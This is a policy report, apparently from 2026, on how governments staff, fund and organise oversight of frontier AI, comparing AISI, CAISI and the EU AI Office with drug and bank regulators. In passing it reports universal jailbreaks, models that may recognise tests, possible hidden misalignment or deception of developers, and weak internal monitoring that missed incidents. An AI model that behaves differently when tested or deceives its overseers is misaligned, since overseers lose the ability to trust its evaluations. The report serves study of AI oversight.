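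Real attacks may not improve at the same rate, because test networks are simpler than most companies' systems and criminals face obstacles besides technical skill.

AISI's findings on safeguards are more mixed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes finding a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of dangerous requests it would normally refuse. However, between two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Developers can evidently make their models much harder to abuse when they try, though not yet secure. In June 2026 AISI also released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Its questions are based on how real users ask,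 in five languages, by text and speech.

On 29 November, AISI's directors interpreted this kind of evidence in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read these passages aloud at a parliamentary hearing the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further passage, in which the institute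 wrote that present safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that it saw no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The forecast depends partly on how fast AI is accelerating research inside companies, and the companies hold most of that evidence. AISI can defend the point about safety techniques from its own testing. That point is also more useful to an overseer, because a company that says its methods will work on a much stronger model would have to produce evidence that Britain's own specialists have not seen.

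### Judging a developer's safety claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the kind of document that such a company might submit. It runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers. The first is that the company's own models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic divides its argument on this danger into eight claims. It first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then argues that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. A later claim is that the company has considered the right dangers.

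Testers can look for hidden abilities, but they cannot check most of the other claims. No test of a finished model can show whether the monitoring inside a company works or whether the company has thought of every danger. Anthropic also lists limitations of its own argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which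 developers use to try to give models the right aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe because it is weak, the argument for its safety doesn't apply to a stronger one. An official who read only the verdict of "low risk" might apply it to the next model, where it would have no support.

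METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk three times in 2026, with a similar result each time. It accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report only because of outside evidence. A particular weakness of that report was its survey of how staff used the model, which had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

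Anthropic passed all three reviews if its conclusions only had to be probably true, but failed at least two if it had to demonstrate them. An overseer in METR's position would have to decide which standard to apply.

This work needs people who can both find a miscounted survey answer and argue about how a model might deceive its makers, and such people are rare. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to understand how evaluations can mislead and to be independent of the company they assess. The October review fell somewhat short of independence because Anthropic could veto or redact it, although it redacted nothing and asked only for minor changes. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had just begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

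### How American drug reviewers do it

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new medicine has had to show that it is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. If the evidence is weak, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the drug off the market without having to prove that it is harmful, and the company pays for the next trial.

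The FDA gets involved long before a company applies to sell a drug. Companies need its permission to begin testing a drug on people, and they usually discuss the design of their largest trials with its staff. When a company applies, the agency has 60 days to check that the application is complete and can refuse to consider it if it isn't. A team that typically includes doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists then reviews it. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran the trials and compare patients' records with the data the company submitted. For a new drug, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug could be a significant improvement on existing treatment. Companies pay fees that support this work, and in return the agency commits to the deadlines.

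Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI when he was prime minister, told The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Drug companies test their own drugs, but the FDA checks the results. Its reviewers receive the data for each patient, so they can rerun the statistics and try analyses the company did not choose. In 2000 a medical journal published six months of results from a large trial of the painkiller celecoxib, which seemed to cause fewer serious stomach problems than older drugs. The trial had lasted longer than that, and FDA reviewers had the complete data, in which the advantage in ulcer complications had largely disappeared. Similarly, METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring in October after seeing unpublished examples.

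Deadlines may weaken even a system as strong as this one. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that after Congress introduced review deadlines in 1992, FDA approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and about four times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious type of warning. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimates are very imprecise. For withdrawals, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

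FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors, and that the association was no longer statistically significant once they corrected the data. Carpenter's team revised its data and stood by the conclusion. In 2012 he and three other political scientists published a further analysis, which again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. The pattern in timing is well established. It is less clear that haste caused the harm, because reviewers may have used all the available time on the most difficult drugs, which would have had more safety problems anyway. Still, the FDA's shortest standard deadline is about six months, so an AI evaluator with ten working days has more reason to worry about haste than a drug reviewer does.

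AI testing has no close equivalent to the clinical trial. A trial gives a drug to some patients and not to others, measures an outcome that the company chose in advance, and recruits people who resemble future patients. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. In general, zero events in *n* cases puts the true rate below roughly 3/*n*. An AI evaluator can easily run 3,000 tests, but the rule holds only if the tests are a fair sample of later use. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and evaluators may not have thought to include the situation that leads to a catastrophe.

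The nearest equivalent is an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with a model's help, and another group attempts it without. Such studies provide better evidence of misuse risk than most benchmarks. But they can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model, and the volunteers may differ from determined criminals. They are also not much use for studying misalignment, where no human misuser is involved. AI developers have therefore not agreed on what a company must show or what result would count as failure.

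### Is the shortage one of science or of staff?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could check. They report how their models score on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks companies should first publish their evidence so that others can work out proper standards. If she is right, a government that hired more evaluators now would still lack trustworthy methods for them to use.

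METR's recent experience partly supports her. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. More staff would not have settled what the evidence meant. The AISI letter makes a similar point about safety techniques.

The reply is that people have to produce the science, and very few have the time. When METR explained what a better assessment of Mythos 5 would need, it listed more time, more tests and more information, and the first two depend largely on staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people to check Anthropic, and that it also lacks independence and authority. Methods are also less of a problem in some areas. Evaluators know roughly how to test hacking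 skills and safeguards, and in those areas they mostly lack people to build harder tasks.

The history of medicine offers some support to both sides. British researchers ran a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948. American law did not require drug companies to provide evidence from controlled studies until 1962, and the FDA spelled out what that meant in regulations in 1970. The method came before the legal requirement, as Cotra would expect, but most companies adopted it only after a regulator with enough scientists to tell good trials from bad ones refused to accept anything less. An agency overseeing AI that hires only people to run existing tests will have little for them to do when those tests stop working, so a good part of its staff should be researchers who can invent new ones.

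### How many evaluators a government would need

A rough calculation with invented inputs can show what the number of staff depends on. Suppose developers release 24 frontier models a year, and an agency tests each one in four risk areas, spending 12 person-weeks on each area. The agency then has 24 × 4 × 12 = 1,152 person-weeks of work a year. If an evaluator has 30 usable weeks a year after holidays, training and research, the agency needs about 38 evaluators.

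That figure assumes that models arrive at regular intervals, but Anthropic and OpenAI released a total of three models on 22 September. Testing three models together takes 3 × 4 × 12 = 144 person-weeks, so an agency with three weeks needs 48 evaluators. If it has only the ten working days that METR had for Mythos 5.1, it needs 72. Longer access before release can therefore reduce the number of evaluators a government needs by more than a modest budget increase would let it hire.

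Routine work would fill 80 per cent of the 48 specialists' usable time, leaving 288 person-weeks a year for building harder tasks. A bigger problem is that they can't stand in for one another. Each risk area has 12 specialists, and a microbiologist is little help when the hacking team falls behind.

Automation could reduce these numbers. Suppose that of the 12 weeks, evaluators spend two on choosing and planning, four on building tasks, four on running the model and getting it to show its full ability, and two on reaching a judgement. AI agents might halve the building time and cut the running time to one week, leaving seven weeks in total. The last row of the table adds one week for people to check the agents' work.

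| Assumption (all invented) | Person-weeks per risk area | Evaluators for a steady year | Evaluators for three models in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 12 | 38 | 48 |
| AI agents build and run many of the tests | 7 | 22 | 28 |
| The same, with a week of human checking | 8 | 26 | 32 |

The extra week is worth paying for. When Anthropic looked for hacking tests that had reached the real internet, it first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. Anthropic reported three incidents, but the search had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth. Staff found the missed transcripts while gathering records to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out.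 No human team could have read so many, and the scan found no further cases as serious. However, it could find only the kind of problem that people had told it to look for, and Claude was checking other Claude models. An overseer would want at least to use a different company's model.

An agency could also assess each company at regular intervals instead of testing every release. METR came to prefer this approach after its pilot review of four developers in early 2026, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and considers it much more promising for misalignment than reviewing one model at the moment of its release. It would not necessarily take less staff time. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took two and a half people about 11 weeks (27.5 person-weeks) on a single question. At that rate, covering six developers twice a year would need 11 evaluators for one such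 question and 44 for four. But the agency would choose its own dates, so it would no longer need extra staff for weeks when several companies launch at once. The drawback is that a dangerous skill in a new model could go unexamined for up to six months. That is too long for hacking, where AISI's figures show abilities more than doubling in that time.

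## Hiring and keeping technical staff

The British civil service appointed 60,544 people in the year to March 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission. Testing every frontier release requires only a few dozen evaluators, but they are much harder to hire than most officials because AI companies want the same people, pay them several times as much and can make an offer within days.

### The people an overseer needs

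Machine-learning specialists do most of the testing, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) hires two kinds. According to its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement of September 2026, research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems that run those experiments reliably at scale. Both work with specialists in particular dangers. In October 2026 AISI was looking for people to work on hacking, chemical and biological risks, AI's influence on human beliefs, and forensics for AI agents.

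AISI has little need for lawyers and investigators, because it cannot compel anyone to act. The EU AI Office needs both, because it has to draft demands for documents so precisely that a company cannot respond with the wrong ones, and its fines have to survive a challenge in court. John Nay and Troy Paredes argue in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* that regulators should employ AI engineers to work alongside their lawyers. Both work for Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal compliance, so they have an interest in regulators adopting the technology. They are probably right about staffing, though, because the office has to know which training logs exist and which ones the law entitles it to see, and a lawyer or engineer working alone may not know both.

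An overseer also needs generalists who know which minister has to act on a finding and how to explain a test result to someone with ten minutes to read it. They are easier to hire than technical staff because most already work in government. AISI's policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the Prime Minister's office and the intelligence agencies.

### How many there are, and who has left

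The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, according to its advertisement for a director, a post it filled in August 2026. It reports that more than 100 of them are technical. The Star gave a total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which probably counted only the technical staff.

CAISI is much smaller. If it spent its whole budget of about $10 million this year on staff, at $250,000 each including benefits and overheads, it could employ 40 people. The number could be higher if NIST lends it staff, but it is unlikely to be close to AISI's. The European Commission planned in 2024 for an AI Office of about 140 people, and in 2025 it said the office had more than 125. That total includes people who fund research and promote the use of AI in industry, so the group supervising frontier models is considerably smaller.

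AISI has replaced most of its leaders in little more than a year, and CAISSI has lost directors too. AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, became the science department's interim head of AI policy in August 2025 (Dunton 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ to replace him temporarily (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, took over in August 2026 (UKTN 2026, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*). Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office.

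The departure of Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, may matter more. In June 2026 he and members of AISI's alignment team announced a non-profit research organisation, later named Resolution. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years, many in Berkeley, California, and hope to raise $100 million to $150 million initially. The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly so that they could speak out if their research showed that alignment was harder than companies hoped. Higher pay might not have kept them at AISI, since they left to build a bigger research programme. Their work may still help overseers everywhere, but British ministers can no longer direct it.

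### Hiring outside the normal rules

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition. That usually means a public advertisement, a fixed closing date and a panel, and it can take months. People who work on frontier AI expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission can exempt an appointment from competition when the civil service needs the exemption. Normally a department finds a candidate and then asks for an exemption.

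In 2024 AISI and the Commission piloted a different method, called a class approval. The Commission approves a set of conditions once, covering the type of role and the interviews a candidate must pass, and AISI can then appoint anyone who meets them. The pilot began with a small number of posts, and the Commission raised the limit after AISI had reported regularly on how it used them. The Commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations, and it publishes the senior appointments made this way. Exemptions accounted for 4,498 appointments across the civil service in 2024–25, or about one in 13.

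Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government, citing the Commission's account. That account comes from the two bodies that designed the scheme, and it has no figures for how long hiring now takes or how many candidates turn AISI down. It does show that a regulator can relax a rule for one team without abandoning the rule.

The scheme's weakness is that its posts are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior AISI appointments notified between April and October 2025, all for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers. Unless AISI extends their contracts or they win open competitions, it could lose all 15 people between spring and autumn 2027.

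Security vetting can limit the work that foreign recruits do in a two-year post. Some of the AI Security Institute's most sensitive work, such as testing models' knowledge of weapons, requires clearance. According to its *Careers* page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. However, the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. An American engineer who moves to London for a 24-month contract would therefore become eligible for mid-level clearance at about the time the contract ends.

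American agencies have several ways to hire technical staff quickly. Direct-hire authority lets an agency facing a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, extended this authority to several kinds of AI specialist in December 2023. Agencies can also appoint temporary experts without competition for up to a year at a time, or borrow staff from universities and non-profits for up to four years. These routes give staff little job security. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal employees who were still on probation, most of them recent hires.

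The European Commission's permanent officials have to pass a competition that can take a year or longer. For the AI Office, the Commission has relied on contract agents, whom it can select faster but generally employ for no more than six years. It also borrows national experts whose governments continue to pay them. Contract agents normally have to be citizens of an EU country, which rules out most people who have worked at the leading developers in California and London. AISI has no such restriction for its technical staff, which may be its largest advantage over the AI Office.

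### What the jobs pay

The table converts dollars at the rate The Star used in May 2026, about $1.35 to the pound.

| Post | Published salary | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, lowest technical level advertised | £65,000–£75,000 | September 2026 |
| AISI, middle level | £105,000–£115,000 | September 2026 |
| AISI, top technical level | £145,000 | September 2026 |
| UK science department, director general for AI | up to £174,000 | February 2026 |
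| US federal employee at the top of the general pay scale | about $197,000 (£147,000) | 2026 |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 (£413,000) plus shares | December 2025 |

AISI reaches these figures by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base, so it is worth about £21,600. An older AISI advertisement, listed on the job site Jobijoba in April 2025, offered the same total for each level. By September 2026 the base pay had risen and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so staff gained only a slightly larger pension while prices kept rising.

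OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads its work on dangerous capabilities, earns nearly three times AISI's top salary before counting shares. Ordinary researchers are a fairer comparison because that job is senior. Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers commonly offered more than $300,000, about twice the salary at AISI's middle level. Shares widen the gap much further. The Star reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion.

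No government is going to match industry pay, but AISI recruits without doing so. Some of its staff told reporters that they had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what they called a government "tour of duty". The institute's advertisements offer influence over policy, plenty of computing power and access to models before release. AISI does not control all of these. In September 2026, while it was advertising pre-release access, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it any.

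A modest pay rise would be affordable. An extra £50,000 a year for each of 100 technical staff would cost £5 million a year before pensions and tax. It would be politically difficult because a senior tester would then earn £195,000, more than the director general responsible for the whole field.

### What other agencies learned about pay and secondments

The United States has let its financial regulators pay above the general federal scale for decades. Congress gave bank supervisors this freedom in 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions collapsed, and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, did not get it until 2002. A year earlier, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found that about a third of the SEC's staff had left in three years. Turnover fell after the change,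 but it is hard to say how much of this was due to pay, because the stock market had crashed and Wall Street was hiring fewer people. Congress could give an AI regulator the same freedom, but CAISI does not have it.

In 2014 Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to create a separate system for cybersecurity staff, with pay based on tested skills instead of degrees and years of service. The department did not launch it until November 2021. Salaries could go as high as the Vice President's, then $255,800. At the time the department had about 2,000 cyber vacancies and planned to fill 150 priority posts through the system in its first year. It made fewer than 200 hires through the system in the first two years. Recruits were also on probation for three years, which put them at risk when the department's cybersecurity agency dismissed about 130 probationary employees in February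 2025.

Higher pay evidently did not solve the problem. The department had to write its own tests, job categories and pay rules before it could hire anyone, which took seven years, longer than frontier AI has been a subject of government policy. AISI added an allowance to an existing pay scale and used an existing legal exemption, which was less elegant but much faster.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre borrows some of the people it needs from companies. Since 2017, its Industry 100 scheme has brought them in part-time, for anything from a day a month to a day or more a week, while their employers keep paying them. The centre gets current knowledge for almost nothing, and the companies get stronger contacts and an employee who understands threats better. The secondees need security clearance.

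The scheme would be difficult to copy for frontier AI because so few companies have the knowledge. An Anthropic engineer on loan to AISI could see unreleased models from OpenAI and Google. Secondees from security firms, hospitals, banks or universities would create fewer conflicts, and could help judge whether a model's skills would cause harm in their own field. Law firms could also lend staff. The Commission's list shows that Britain's competition regulator took 12 lawyers from law firms in September 2025, for five to eight months each. But an AI overseer may have only six or so companies to deal with, which would make it harder to keep a lawyer away from a former client than it is for a regulator with hundreds of cases.

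### When an overseer loses its staff

Some of the best evidence on losing experienced staff comes from 1983, when the office that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved about 300 miles from Little Rock to Dallas. It was one of twelve regional offices working for the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it. Examinations fell by roughly a third in the following year, and new recruits needed time to learn the job.

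Kandrac and Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve, used the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). The savings banks' legal obligations did not change, and the office kept all its powers. Kandrac and Schlusche treat the reason for the move as unrelated to the health of the banks, so they could compare savings banks in the five states with those elsewhere. After the move, savings banks in the district grew faster and put more of their money into risky property lending. More of them failed, at a greater cost to the public. In 1986 the Bank Board had to send about 250 supervisors and examiners from other regions to Texas to catch up.

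Texas also had an oil and property boom in those years, and its state rules for savings banks were unusually loose. The study partly accounts for this by comparing the same institutions before and after the move, and with others elsewhere. But a local boom that took off at about the same time would look much the same in the data. The study is still unusually useful for AI because the move took away only staff, and the firms seem to have noticed their absence.

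In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City and lost most of their staff. The Government Accountability Office later found that the agencies had returned to their earlier size in about two years, but with a much less experienced workforce. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office does not require anyone to leave London. The greater danger for AISI is that people leave in groups, as the alignment researchers did when they followed Irving, or as could happen when a batch of contracts ends together.

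### The revolving door

An official who hopes for a job at a company they regulate may go easy on it, and a former official who works for such a company may use friends and inside knowledge on its behalf. Both can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. But an AI overseer has to recruit from industry, because that is where people learn how frontier models work, and few people would leave industry for a regulator if they could never go back.

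*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses publicly available career histories of American banking regulators to study moves between regulators and banks. It found that people moved in both directions more often when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect more regulators to leave for banks when enforcement was weak. Its explanation is that regulators learn valuable skills when they are busy, and that banks hire them for those skills. It also found that regulators were staying for shorter periods over time, especially the better educated ones, a pattern that people running AI institutes will recognise.

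These results concern overall flows, which could easily hide a few corrupt bargains. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked at individual decisions by examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office on whether to grant patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

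An AI evaluator's position is closer to a patent examiner's. A small team judges one company's model, and everyone on the team knows which companies might hire them. AISI's staff can do less for a future employer than patent examiners can, because they cannot approve or block anything, but they could still soften a report. If Britain gave the institute legal powers, it would need to introduce stricter rules on conflicts of interest at the same time.

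### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic prompted a public argument in Britain in September 2026. Clifford had advised two prime ministers, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, on AI, and was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 1 September he started work at Anthropic, leading its relations with governments outside North America, according to an announcement quoted by Penfrat (2026). He intended to remain chair of ARIA.

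Officials had known about Clifford's job since 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company, as the science minister, Chris McDonald, later explained in a letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). The public learned of the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment officials had made, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step aside from particular decisions.

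Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The safeguards had lasted five days (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026). The government kept him on as chair until 6 November to allow for a handover, so he held both jobs for about nine weeks. During that time ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.

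Tom Darling was harsher in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* (2026), arguing that British startups would now be competing against a very well-connected lobbyist who was meant to be their champion. In fairness, ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, officials assessed the conflict before Clifford started, and Onwurah did not accuse him of misusing his position. Stepping aside from some decisions is a normal way to deal with a narrow conflict, but this one was wide because so much of ARIA's work touches AI. The ban on partnerships also meant that ARIA lost a possible partner for two months. McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards and ordered a review of the department's processes, but he did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious to manage.

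### Rules that could manage such conflicts

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he took the post, a choice he called "expensive". A requirement that new staff sell their shares in developers is simple to check and removes the largest financial reason to favour a company. It will also put off some good candidates, particularly developers' employees who cannot yet sell their shares.

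American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter affecting a company they are negotiating a job with. An AI overseer could go further by requiring staff to report any approach from a developer about a job, then moving them to another company's model. Such reassignments are feasible with 100 technical staff but would be awkward in a team of ten.

Britain's rules on the jobs civil servants take after leaving government apply to senior officials for two years, according to *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. The Civil Service Commission has advised on the most senior cases since October 2025, according to its *Advising on exits* (2026). The rules are weak because there is little penalty for ignoring them. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, urged the government to explore sanctions, according to Allott's *Cabinet Office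 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). In November the Civil Service Commission published its own review, which recommended ways to modernise the system. Pat McFadden, the minister who reorganised the vetting in 2025, worried instead that the old system was too slow and "puts people off government roles", according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*.

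Both concerns are justified for AI, and the right restriction probably depends on the job. A former adviser who becomes a lobbyist is valuable to a company because of the people they know, so a long ban on lobbying former colleagues makes sense. An engineer on a 24-month contract is valuable for their skills, and a two-year ban on joining any developer would last as long as the job itself. For engineers, a shorter break before joining a company whose models they tested would let their inside knowledge go out of date, and the state could pay them during it. Six months at AISI's top salary costs £72,500, so covering all 15 specialists whose contracts end in 2027 would cost just under £1.1 million.

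## Money, computing power and procurement

Paying all 15 specialists during such a break would cost less than 2 per cent of AISI's annual budget but about 15 per cent of CAISI's. An overseer's budget limits how many tests it can run and affects how much it has to accept from the companies it tests.

### What the overseers have to spend

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American centre in the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call. A House bill that would establish the centre in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC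 News. Developers can benefit from a better-funded tester because credible official results reassure their customers.

As a rough estimate based on the earlier assumptions, testing 24 models a year in four risk areas takes about 38 evaluators. At $250,000 each, they would cost $9.5 million, leaving CAISSI $500,000 for computing, managers and everything else.

AISI is much better off, but until this autumn its budget was shrinking. In October 2025 the science department planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The department called these figures a guide and kept the freedom to move money between programmes. The same plans give £131 million in 2026–27, more than twice AISI's share, to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain Britain's standards for units such as the kilogram.

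In October 2026 ministers announced an additional £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spreads this evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100 million a year, more than 13 times CAISSI's present budget. The package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Britain is therefore putting more than twice as much new money into protection against attacks as into examining the models.

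The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it is part of the Commission. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, puts its funding at €46.5 million, against £100 million for AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Both are start-up sums, not annual budgets, so staff numbers are a better guide. The office has more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members*. Assuming each of those 40 costs €130,000 a year, the unit's staff cost about €5 million a year, which is closer to CAISI's level than to AISI's.

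The office's duties are also growing. Amendments to the AI Act put it in sole charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 more full-time staff for these duties, according to a Council of the EU document. A European Parliament summary of the amended Act states that the Commission will provide "adequate" resources, but nobody can enforce this commitment until "adequate" is defined. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, though some staff in other units also work on these models.

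### Comparing them with older regulators

| Body | Money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million in 2026 | US taxpayers |
| AISI | £60 million ($81 million) planned for 2026–27, before the October addition | UK taxpayers |
| OCC, which supervises American national banks | about $1.2 billion in 2024 | the banks |
| CISA, the American cybersecurity agency | about $2.9 billion in 2024 | US taxpayers |
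| FDA, which regulates drugs, medical devices and most food | about $7 billion in 2024 | taxpayers and industry, roughly half each |

The FDA has about 700 times as much money as CAISSI, but it also inspects food factories and approves heart valves. CISA also has a broader job, which includes helping to defend the networks of the whole civilian government. Per company overseen, CAISSI looks better funded than the OCC, the bank supervisor. CAISSI spends roughly $1.7 million on each of about six leading developers, while the OCC spends roughly $1.2 million on each of about 1,000 banks.

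That average is also misleading. A Senate inquiry into JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses found that the OCC had about 65 examiners at that bank alone. CAISI could not afford 65 employees in total. The examiners did not catch the losses in time, so a large staff does not guarantee good oversight. Much of the cost of testing AI is also fixed. Building a hacking test or a secure room for classified work costs the same whether the overseer monitors six companies or 60, so its budget can't shrink in proportion to the number of companies.

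Budget totals are good evidence of how seriously a government takes a job, and $10 million suggests that Congress does not yet think of frontier AI as a regulated industry. But older regulators' budgets are a poor guide to how much money would be enough, because none of those regulators has had to rebuild its tests every few months.

### Computing power

When an agency tests a closed model, the model runs on the developer's servers, and the agency either pays for each token (a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word) or receives free credits. The agency runs the rest of the test on separate computers, including, for example, the simulated company network that an AI agent tries to break into. To test an open-weight model, the agency has to run the model too, which takes many specialised chips.

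Agents cost far more to test than chatbots because they work in a loop, and at every step the model reads what has happened so far. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps to attempt a long hacking task, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step. It reads 50 million tokens in total and writes half a million. At $0.50 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, one attempt costs $25 + $12.50 = $37.50. Results vary between attempts, so testers have to repeat each task. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks cost $75,000. Testing four risk areas this way costs $300,000 per model, or $7.2 million a year for 24 models.

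These inputs are invented but not extravagant. Their total would be 72 per cent of CAISI's budget and about 9 per cent of AISI's.

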